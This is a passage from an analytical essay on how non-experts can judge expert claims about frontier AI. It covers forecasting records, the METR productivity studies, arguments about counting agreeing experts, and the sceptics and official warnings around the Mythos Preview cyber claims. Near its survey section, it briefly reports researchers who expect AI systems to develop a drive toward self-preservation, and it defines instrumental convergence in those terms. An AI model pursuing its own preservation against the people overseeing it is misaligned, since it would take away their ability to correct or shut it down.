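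Huang then used a computer model to show that records can mislead people even without any of these problems. The agents in the model try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every agent tosses the coin once and can see how accurate the others' past predictions have been. In one version, the agents learn only from their own tosses. In another, they also move their opinions towards those of the agents with the best records. This makes the community less accurate, and it makes an agent's reputation a much poorer guide to the accuracy of their beliefs.

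After a few tosses, some agents have good records by luck, and others start copying them. By the time the records are long enough to be reliable, all the agents believe nearly the same thing, so their records no longer distinguish good judges from bad. The agents' accuracy improved greatly when they waited 50 rounds before consulting one another.

Huang's model exaggerates the danger of copying because its agents, unlike people, can't explain their reasons to each other. It is too optimistic in another respect, because Huang's coin has the same bias throughout, whereas the abilities of frontier AI systems change within months. Few commentators have made 50 scored predictions about AI, and those who have made them over several years were predicting very different systems at the beginning and the end.

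### When experience teaches

When an expert has no scored record, a novice can ask whether the expert's work was the kind that teaches good judgment. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared research on many occupations. Astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges tended to judge well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers tended to judge badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to their tasks. People learn to judge well when the things they judge stay fairly constant, similar problems keep coming up and they find out whether they were right.

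Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion from opposite sides in 2009. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent, and Kahneman was famous for documenting the mistakes of confident people. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and the person has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could recognise an infection in a premature baby before a blood test detected it. Anaesthetists soon find out if they have made a mistake, but radiologists may never hear whether a diagnosis was right.

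Kahneman and Klein warned against taking confidence as a sign of skill, because people who lack this kind of practice can feel as sure as those who have had it. They also pointed out that a professional may have sound intuitions about one part of the job and poor ones about another.

People evaluating frontier AI get quick, useful feedback on only some of their judgments. A penetration tester finds out within days whether she got into a network, and networks change slowly enough for the lesson to stay useful. She gets no such feedback on what next year's AI will be able to do. Curl's maintainers usually know within hours whether the bug in an AI-generated report is real, and they have now done this hundreds of times. They should be very good at judging which reports deserve attention, though a new model may make different kinds of mistakes.

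AI practitioners learn quickly what the current model can do, especially in programming, where they can check whether the code runs. But they get a new lesson about progress only when a new model appears. If that happened twice a year, they would get 20 lessons in ten years, fewer than Huang's agents needed. Developers' staff get more feedback because they can compare many unreleased models with their expectations. Outside evaluators who give successive models the same tests also get regular feedback, until the models score so well that the tests can no longer measure improvement.

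Academic critics often get the least feedback, because many of their predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. The claim that "language models will remain unreliable" is compatible with almost any new model, as is a developer's promise that its technology will transform science. None of these groups gets regular feedback about severe consequences, which are rare and which people try to prevent.

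### Can developers tell whether AI makes them faster?

In early 2025, METR tested whether regularly using AI shows people how much it helps them. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task and measured how long the task took.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, the tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked to predict the result had expected a saving of nearly 40 per cent.

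The study is small and its tools are now far out of date, but it is still useful evidence about self-reports. A programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Programmers get plenty of feedback on whether their code works but almost none on how much time they saved. So their estimates of time saved, the judgment they feel best placed to make, do not meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition.

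Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, and it reported in February 2026 that the result had probably reversed. Programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4 per cent less. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of programmers said they had held back some tasks that METR might have made them do without it.

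The 2025 study is therefore not good evidence that AI slows programmers down today. METR itself concluded from its work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 that AI was speeding up research. But the Anthropic employees who said in emoji polls that a model made them about 12 times faster were making the same kind of judgment as the programmers in METR's 2025 study, and had no more chance to see how fast they would have been without AI. Those programmers said they were about 20 per cent faster when they were slower. A year later the claim may have been true of some of them, but it was a poor measurement when they made it.

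### Specialists against superforecasters

Forecasting tournaments come closer to a usable record because everyone answers the same questions before anyone knows the results. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and biology, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions.

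The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI systems' results in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
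|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the specialists gave the right answer nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups did very badly. If we treat their probabilities as yes-or-no forecasts, the specialists' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95.

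The AI results are weak evidence that people should trust specialists about AI, because across all the scored questions, specialists answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The specialists did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Specialists also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Perhaps specialists expect rapid progress in whatever they study, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. The four AI results are also closely related, so they are nearer to one independent result than to four.

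Neither group's individual forecasters beat two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the existing trend would continue. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Still, a commentator who has been right mainly by predicting no change has not shown much skill.

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's first 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. So far, then, short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose long-term views to believe, as the tournament's designers had hoped it would. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, above all about AI. Neither group moved the other much in four months of discussion, though both had incentives to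 share their best arguments.

People who follow AI closely made better forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and worried about AI's dangers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7. They were somewhat too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, forecasting 88 per cent when the result was 80.9.

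The forecasters did much worse on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions. They expected a top score of 62 per cent, but the best model reached 82. Some had assumed that developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. They also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The group underestimated both figures even though it was unusually inclined to expect fast progress. Those who thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

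### The newest expert forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question used METR's time horizon, which measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert. The panel predicted the longest task that a model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The best result when the round opened was an hour and a half. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

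On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The model had already passed the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the experts'. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened, so participants could have known that a stronger model existed, though they could not have known METR's figure.

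Forecasters learn from such mistakes. In 2022 superforecasters predicted slower progress than the experts did, but in this round they expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2028, two years sooner than the experts. Their estimate of AI's overall impact by 2040 had also risen about twice as much as the experts' since the previous summer. Someone who still adjusts superforecasters' predictions for the excessive caution of 2022 may be repeating a correction the superforecasters have already made.

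Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Todd has an interest in this conclusion, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he also reports his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

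AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. The expert panel's first report was more optimistic, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would at least help to solve one by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The panel's forecast would get a decent Brier score of 0.16 for this, although the event came 14 years before the forecast's deadline. A score based only on whether something happens by a given date can hide a large error about when it happens.

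Todd attributes some of his errors to expecting test scores to rise by a constant amount, so that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent would be matched later by a rise from 10 to 12. If each step of progress doubles the score while it is low, the later rise would be from 10 to 20. A model that fails nearly every question can therefore be starting to improve rapidly while appearing not to improve at all.

### Company leaders and critics

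Tournaments rarely include the people newspapers quote. Their predictions are hard to choose fairly, because selective quotation can make any chief executive or critic look foolish. The table below therefore applies the same rule to both sides. It includes predictions about AI's abilities by the head of a frontier developer or a prominent critic if the deadline has passed and someone else has graded them in one of two public lists. The lists are Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

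| Who | Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | In 2025: AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months | False (Taylor); missed (Ledger) |
| Elon Musk, xAI | In 2024: AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025 | Mostly false (Taylor); missed (Ledger) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 | Missed (Ledger) |
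| Gary Marcus, critic | No system would do more than four of ten listed tasks by the end of 2025 | Correct (Taylor) |

The company leaders got none of their three predictions right, and the critic was right on the only one graded. This is weaker evidence against the leaders than it looks, because the Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Taylor admits that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. Two of the grades also depend on how the prediction is read. Taylor marked Amodei wrong "in the relevant sense", because counting lines of code is a poor measure of who does the programming. Altman had written only that we "may see" agents join the workforce in 2025, and it is hard to say what would have proved that false.

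Marcus has also published longer lists of forecasts. *Review of past predictions* sorts his forecasts for 2025 by confidence, which most commentators don't do, and *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. Some were specific, such as that AI would replace less than 10 per cent of the workforce. But he also predicted that unreliability and "reasoning flubs" would continue to "haunt" generative AI, which a single embarrassing mistake by any model would have confirmed. In many cases he predicted that something would stay as it was, and the tournament showed that predicting no change can score well without any knowledge of the subject.

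The ten tasks in the table come from a bet between Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91 per cent chance of winning (20 ÷ 22) to break even. Accepting the bet therefore implied that he was very confident AI would succeed, while Marcus needed little confidence that it would fail, although he had expressed plenty in public.

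The rule behind the table also leaves out a forecast that went the other way. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd chose this exchange after he knew the outcome, so it shouldn't count for much in scoring either forecaster. But before the results were in, Taylor's list had recorded Schmidt's view that AI would probably produce world-class mathematicians within a year.

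The boldest predictions by company leaders have not yet been resolved. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Amodei said in early 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Altman expected human-level general intelligence before the end of President Trump's term. Todd suggests that when company leaders predict something within six months, readers should expect it in six to 18. That rule would have worked fairly well for the past year and a half, but nobody has tested it on claims this broad.

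### Discounting a type of judgment

Taylor found that most of the 2025 predictions on her list had overestimated AI, whereas Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated it. They looked at different kinds of predictions. Taylor's list is full of broad claims, such as AI surpassing every human or replacing half of all office workers, while Todd mostly looked at test scores, mathematical problems and revenue. In recent years, people have underestimated AI on narrow, clearly measurable tasks, and the most quoted enthusiasts have overestimated how much the wider world would change. Revenue is an exception, since it grew much faster than even enthusiasts predicted.

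These records therefore justify discounting particular kinds of statement, whoever makes them:

- "AI will not do this soon", when the task has a definite test and models have begun to improve at it. Both specialists and superforecasters have been too slow here, and academic researchers were decades out on mathematics.
- "AI will do most of this job by next year." The company leaders' graded predictions were of this kind, and they failed or came late.
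- "AI makes me several times faster", when nobody has timed the work both ways.

Reports about the present from people who get quick feedback deserve much less skepticism. For example, a maintainer who says half of this month's AI bug reports were real has checked them.

The records are too limited to rank individuals, since the table of named predictions has only one entry for each person. Four related surprises are also not enough evidence to tell how much better specialists are than superforecasters. The same people also do well on one kind of judgment and badly on another. Marcus was right that AI would not do most of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, but wrong about mathematics. Newport was right that other models could find software flaws, but probably wrong that Mythos Preview was an older model tuned for a few tests.

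The records also don't show how large a discount should be. Suppose a security professional puts the chance that AI will pass a certain hacking test within a year at 5 per cent. A reader might reasonably raise that to 15 or 20, but not to 80, since some tests stay hard for years. It also helps to know when the forecaster last changed their mind. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the survey of 2025 forecasts, published predictions for 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) records that within about a month she thought her software engineering predictions were "much too conservative".

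## Deciding how much agreement among experts adds

Track records are usually too thin to rank individual experts, so one alternative is to count how many agree. American courts did something similar from 1923 to 1993, when the main test for admitting scientific testimony was whether its basis had gained "general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court then made acceptance one consideration among several.

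Goldman concluded that another expert's agreement should make a novice more confident in a claim only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

### Goldman's argument in numbers

Suppose Ann, an expert, believes a capability claim, and Ben, another expert, agrees with her. The likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is a product:

joint ratio = ratio for Ann's opinion × ratio Ben adds

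ratio Ben adds = P(Ben agrees, given that Ann believes the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Ben agrees, given that Ann believes the claim and it is false)

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio the follower adds is 1 ÷ 1. The novice therefore learns nothing new from the follower, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four got it from the same place. Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 40 per cent of the time adds nothing if that figure is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs.

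Suppose Ann is right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the claim is true. Her opinion has a ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. If Ben is equally good and judges separately, his agreement also has a ratio of 3. But suppose he repeats Ann's opinion with a probability of 0.8 and judges for himself the rest of the time. If Ann believes a true claim, the probability that he agrees is 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.75) = 0.95. If she believes a false one, it is 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.85. The table shows how much his agreement adds for a reader who began at 50 per cent.

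| Ben | Ratio he adds | Joint ratio | Reader's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges separately | 3 | 9 | 90% |
| Repeats Ann 80 per cent of the time | 0.95 ÷ 0.85, about 1.12 | about 3.4 | 77% |
| Always repeats Ann | 1 | 3 | 75% |

It would take about ten people who each copied Ann 80 per cent of the time to add as much as one separate judge.

Ben's disagreement is much stronger evidence than his agreement. He can contradict Ann only when he has judged for himself, which happens with a probability of 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is one-third, the same as for a separate judge's dissent, and it completely cancels Ann's opinion. Dissent from someone who usually repeats one side's views therefore deserves attention.

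Goldman describes two ways in which Ben's agreement with Ann can add something. Ben may reach his view without relying on Ann, for instance by running his own experiment. Or he may start from Ann's reasons, look hard for objections she missed and find that they fail. Goldman thought scientists criticise one another enough for a novice to presume some independence among them, so agreement among nearly all of them may be evidence for their view. When opinion is more evenly divided, a small group whose members are reliable and think independently can outweigh a larger one. For example, Goldman wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

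### Can a follower's opinion count?

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) agrees with Goldman that it is often a bad idea to decide by counting the experts on each side. But he denies Goldman's premise that an opinion wholly dependent on another expert's adds nothing to it. Coady argues that this is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing.

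One can construct a case in which the principle fails. Suppose a reader thinks Ann is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 75 per cent of the time, or no better than a coin toss. Her opinion then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.625 ÷ 0.375, or 1.67. Ben never examines her claims, but he chose carefully whom to follow, and he is four times as likely to follow a good judge as a coin-tosser. Learning that he follows Ann raises the chance that she is a good judge to 80 per cent, and the ratio for her opinion to 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. Ben's agreement therefore strengthens the case for her claim, even though he hasn't examined it.

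Goldman's formula gives the right answer here because Ben is more likely to agree with Ann when she is right than when she is wrong. It would be a mistake to assume that a follower's agreement is always equally likely in both cases. But Ben's agreement adds only what the reader can learn about Ann from his choice to follow her, so it adds nothing if the reader already knows how good she is or if Ben chose her for her charm.

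Coady also uses economists' work on information cascades to show what is right in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people decide in turn and can see what earlier people decided. If the first two accept a claim, the third may sensibly accept it too, even if her own evidence points weakly the other way. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand reasonable people can agree on the basis of two people's evidence.

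Coady ends with a qualified defence of relying on the number of experts who agree. The objection does not undermine Goldman's question of whether a person would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. But Goldman's conclusion that followers' agreement adds no evidence holds only where the novice has no reason to think the followers chose their leader well.

### How much dependence is too much?

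An outsider may be unable to answer Goldman's question. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that good scientists constantly depend on one another, not only on their co-authors. A biologist will lose confidence in a hypothesis that conflicts with evolution, even if she has no special knowledge of evolutionary theory, and she may ignore a line of research because others in her field have given up on it. The proper amount of deference varies between and within fields, so judging it takes expertise that a novice lacks.

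Dissenters can exploit the principle that only independent opinions count. Levy notes that climate contrarians regularly accuse mainstream scientists of "groupthink", and a novice who has just learned the principle may find this persuasive. Counting citations doesn't show whether the accusation is true, because a field may ignore a dissenter's papers either for being bad or because its members have united against the dissenter.

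Levy is right that a reader can't tell whether the experts in a whole field, such as biology, defer to each other too much. But readers can often find out what a particular opinion is based on, because people who comment in public tend to link to their evidence. Two experts who learned their methods from the same textbook can still test a model separately, but if they both cite the same test, the reader has only one result.

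### The experiment behind the sceptics

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* names five commentators who cited Fort's test, in which small models recognised flaws in code he had already picked out for them. They were Schneier, Marcus, Newport, and the security specialists Davi Ottenheimer and Rock Lambros. *Against credulous AI hype* is a sixth source that cites the test. It calls the test "an independent analysis", although Fort's company sells its own system for finding flaws.

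Newport's list of sceptical findings counted AISLE's experiment twice. It also included Schneier's claim that nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws. Schneier made that claim on 13 April in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, citing AISLE's evidence. Three entries on Newport's list were therefore based on one experiment.

These commentators had other arguments too. Only one of Marcus's reasons in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* relied on the small models. The others were that the Firefox test had sandboxing turned off and that the model was only incrementally better than recent ones. *Against credulous AI hype* points to a test in which Mythos Preview fully succeeded at a type of exploit 72 per cent of the time, nearly always using the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the figure fell to 4.4 per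 cent. That drop is a good reason not to generalise from the 72 per cent, and it doesn't depend on AISLE, since Anthropic ran the test.

Schneier also disagreed with many sceptics. He called the announcement "very much a PR play", but wrote in the same post that the new models produced effective exploits without human involvement and could chain several bugs together. He reported no test of his own, so he may well have based this view on Anthropic's write-up. Even so, he accepted the claim about exploits, and classing him simply as a sceptic would miss that.

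Six sceptics argued that cheaper models could find the same flaws, but between them they cited only one experiment, Fort's. A seventh commentator citing it would have added very little evidence. A new experiment could add much more because it might come out differently, as one at the security firm Semgrep did. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Semgrep gave other models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and told them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed out the function to look at.

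Semgrep sells code-scanning products, and Fort's later work suggests that a better set-up might have helped the models. A hacker known as LiveOverflow also ran his own comparison and found that small models could match large ones if he ran them several times, though he didn't measure false alarms. A reader can learn more from these experiments together than from any number of essays about Fort's.

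Someone who starts from another person's work can still add evidence. After reading Fort's results, Chase Brower gave one of Fort's models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. Fort then repeated the check on six models and published the results, which showed that only one recognised the repair every time.

### The announcement behind the alarms

Officials on three continents warned about Mythos Preview that spring, and their warnings could easily be mistaken for confirmation from several governments. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on 7 April, the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to discuss the risk. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, but the White House adviser Kevin Hassett later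 confirmed the meeting in a television interview, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). His confirmation is excellent evidence that the meeting took place but hardly any evidence about what the model could do.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's disclosed talks with the US government. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* traces Anthropic's decision to withhold the model to its internal testing. American officials may have known more than they told the public, but their known evidence came from Anthropic.

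Within days, Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, warned of significant consequences. *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) quotes its president, Claudia Plattner, as saying that the agency had talked to the developers but had not yet been able to test the model. Politico asked eight European agencies, and only the BSI confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe’s AI safety apparatus*.

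Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said only that Mythos "appears capable" of quickly finding and exploiting weaknesses in banks' software, in a speech reported by Reuters (*Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns*, 2026). On 30 April, Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2026), named Mythos in a letter to banks, insurers and pension funds. APRA reported no test of the model and referred them to advice from the country's signals intelligence agency. In the same letter, it criticised company boards for relying too much on vendors' presentations about AI.

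None of these four warnings cited a test by the body that issued it. A British statement in May is harder to classify. The FCA, which regulates financial firms, said jointly with the Bank of England and the Treasury that current models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". The statement gives no source for this, but the British government had its own evidence by then, because the AI Security Institute had run Mythos Preview on tests it built itself. If the model had been no better than its predecessors, the institute would probably have found out, so its report deserved far more weight than another regulator's letter.

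Officials also had good reason to issue a warning without being convinced. A central banker who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model can break into banks would be right to warn the banks. Since he would say much the same at 80 per cent, his warning would be weak evidence that the model can do it, even if he had formed his view independently.

Later official statements may rest on an agency's own use of Mythos, not only on what Anthropic told it. In June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to get access to the model.

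### Surveys of AI researchers

Survey answers may have a common source even when a large number of people are asked separately, so a survey may not avoid the problem of a few commentators copying each other. It also matters a great deal who replies.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies. Most of those he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections and the safety researchers in a Cambridge fellowship programme. Two-thirds of those who replied were academics. Only 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, so the averages for that group are based on about ten people at most.

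When only 10 per cent of researchers answer a survey, the results can differ widely from what researchers as a whole think. Suppose 30 per cent of researchers are worried about AI, and 16 per cent of them answer a survey about it, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. The overall response rate would be about 10 per cent, and 46 per cent of the replies would come from worried researchers. These figures are invented, and the bias could equally run the other way, but a reader can't rule out an error of that size.

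The wording of survey questions matters at least as much. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two positions are compatible, but a newspaper headline based on one figure would give a different impression of expert opinion from a headline based on the other.

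A much larger survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023, shows the same sensitivity. Its 2,778 respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a considered view of the technology. The monthly expert panel described in the previous section is newer and asks about specific results with deadlines, which leaves less room for this kind of confusion.

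Field also asked how well respondents knew the subject. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the central problem of AI safety. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

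Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. The finding also suggests that some researchers dismiss arguments they haven't read, as Yampolskiy complained. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about it, and the correlation alone doesn't show which came first. Researchers can also know the field without knowing a particular term. More than 40 per cent of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory, and many of them presumably use it every day without calling it that.

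The answers also clustered. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. If someone's general view of AI produces all of these answers, a second expert's agreement on every point should count as one agreement rather than several.

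Surveys like these are good evidence of what a profession thinks, but they are evidence about AI itself only to the extent that respondents' knowledge would have led them to answer differently if the facts were different. A researcher who builds models may have that kind of knowledge about the pace of progress, but hardly any respondent to a general survey could have it about the hacking ability of a restricted model.

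### Reports by expert panels

Members of an expert panel, unlike survey respondents, argue with one another before they publish. The best-known panel in this field writes the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the 2026 edition, to which more than 100 experts contributed. The report reviews existing research and involved no new model tests, though some of its authors test models elsewhere.

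The report describes disagreements among experts instead of averaging their estimates. An average would be useless on some questions. Field notes that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks it is effectively zero. The average of the two is close to 50 per cent, which neither of them believes.

If a hundred contributors approve a passage about hacking that rests on one developer's system card, the evidence still comes from one developer. The panel's agreement adds the second kind of support that Goldman described, because people with different views looked for objections to a reading of the evidence and accepted it. That support is stronger when members were free to dissent, and readers have a reason to believe they were if the report records disagreements on some questions.

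The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so anyone who quoted it in April on whether AI could help hackers was citing a careful review of earlier models.

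## Whether a non-expert can apply these tests

A non-expert can tell from the dates that a report published in February does not cover a model announced in April. Most other checks on experts are harder, because the reader has to decide whether a tester had good enough access, how far a financial interest distorts a statement, and whether two experts reached their judgments independently. Levy argues that novices can't make these decisions in the disputes where they most need to, because making them well takes expertise they lack.

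Levy accepts that Goldman's five criteria separate good experts from bad ones, and he thinks people already use something like them. But Goldman also wanted the criteria to distinguish novices who trust well from novices who trust badly, and Levy thinks none of them can.

A novice can't use credentials to settle a lasting dispute, because both sides have them. The people who manufactured doubt about climate change could call on Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Relying on someone qualified to judge the experts doesn't solve the problem, since the novice then has to choose that person. Climate sceptics take money from industry, but they reply that scientists have interests too, because they live on grants and want prestige. Levy doesn't think the two pressures are equal, but he argues that someone who is really unsure whom to trust has no way to compare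 them.

Track records help with easy questions. A driver can tell whether new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out whether a mechanic replaces too many pads, she would need a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. Levy adds that when a record is easy to read, people have usually read it already and the dispute is over.

Levy then compares novices with Ballantyne's trespassers, the experts who pass judgment in fields they don't know. If such people are unreliable, someone with no expertise can hardly do better. He argues that people who apply the criteria are really extending trust they already have. A viewer of Fox News and a reader of the New York Times both respond sensibly to a caption giving an expert's position and institution, because each trusts the outlet to choose experts well. Someone who relies on unreliable sources will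 end up trusting unreliable experts, however carefully they check.

### How far the argument reaches

Levy's first step treats noticing a problem and working out its size as one task. Anybody who read Epoch AI's disclosure about FrontierMath could see that OpenAI had a conflict of interest, but no reader could work out how much this had affected o3's score. Levy is right about the second task, but noticing the problem was enough to justify holding the belief less firmly and waiting for the retest.

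His examples are also old disputes. After decades of argument over climate change, each side has found people with good credentials and prepared answers to the obvious questions. The dispute over Mythos Preview was only days old when the first sceptics wrote about it, and a reader who followed their links could find in an afternoon that several of them relied on the same experiment. Such checks will probably become less useful as companies and critics learn which signs readers look for.

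The comparison with trespassing is only partly fair. Levy defines trespassing as settling a question in someone else's field by assessing the evidence oneself. A reader who learns that a penetration tester never used the model has not settled any question about computer security. She comes closer to trespassing when she decides how much the tester's inexperience with the model matters, but judging the tester somewhat less likely to be right takes less knowledge than reaching a verdict on the claim. Levy also accepts that the criteria filter out some bad testimony and that a reminder to check an expert's funding sometimes helps.

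His claim that the criteria only extend existing trust is harder to answer. Someone convinced that AI companies and evaluators are all colluding to sell AI could read METR's account of Anthropic's redactions as proof, and no checklist would change their mind. Other readers can start from what the two sides agree on, a method Levy mentions in passing. For instance, Anthropic's researchers and their critics agreed that the Firefox test had no browser sandbox, so a reader could rely on that fact without choosing between them.

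Levy himself proposes changing the surroundings in which people choose. Trade associations and stock exchanges arose to vouch for sellers whom buyers no longer knew personally, and he wants something similar for experts. Journalists already do some of this vouching, but they are often novices too. Time cites the media scholar Matt Carlson's observation that quoting a claim lets journalists pass it on without deciding whether it is true.

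### What an ordinary search can find

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), was much more confident in citizens. She assumed a person with a secondary education and basic web skills, and asked what that person could find in the first few search results or one prominent link beyond them.

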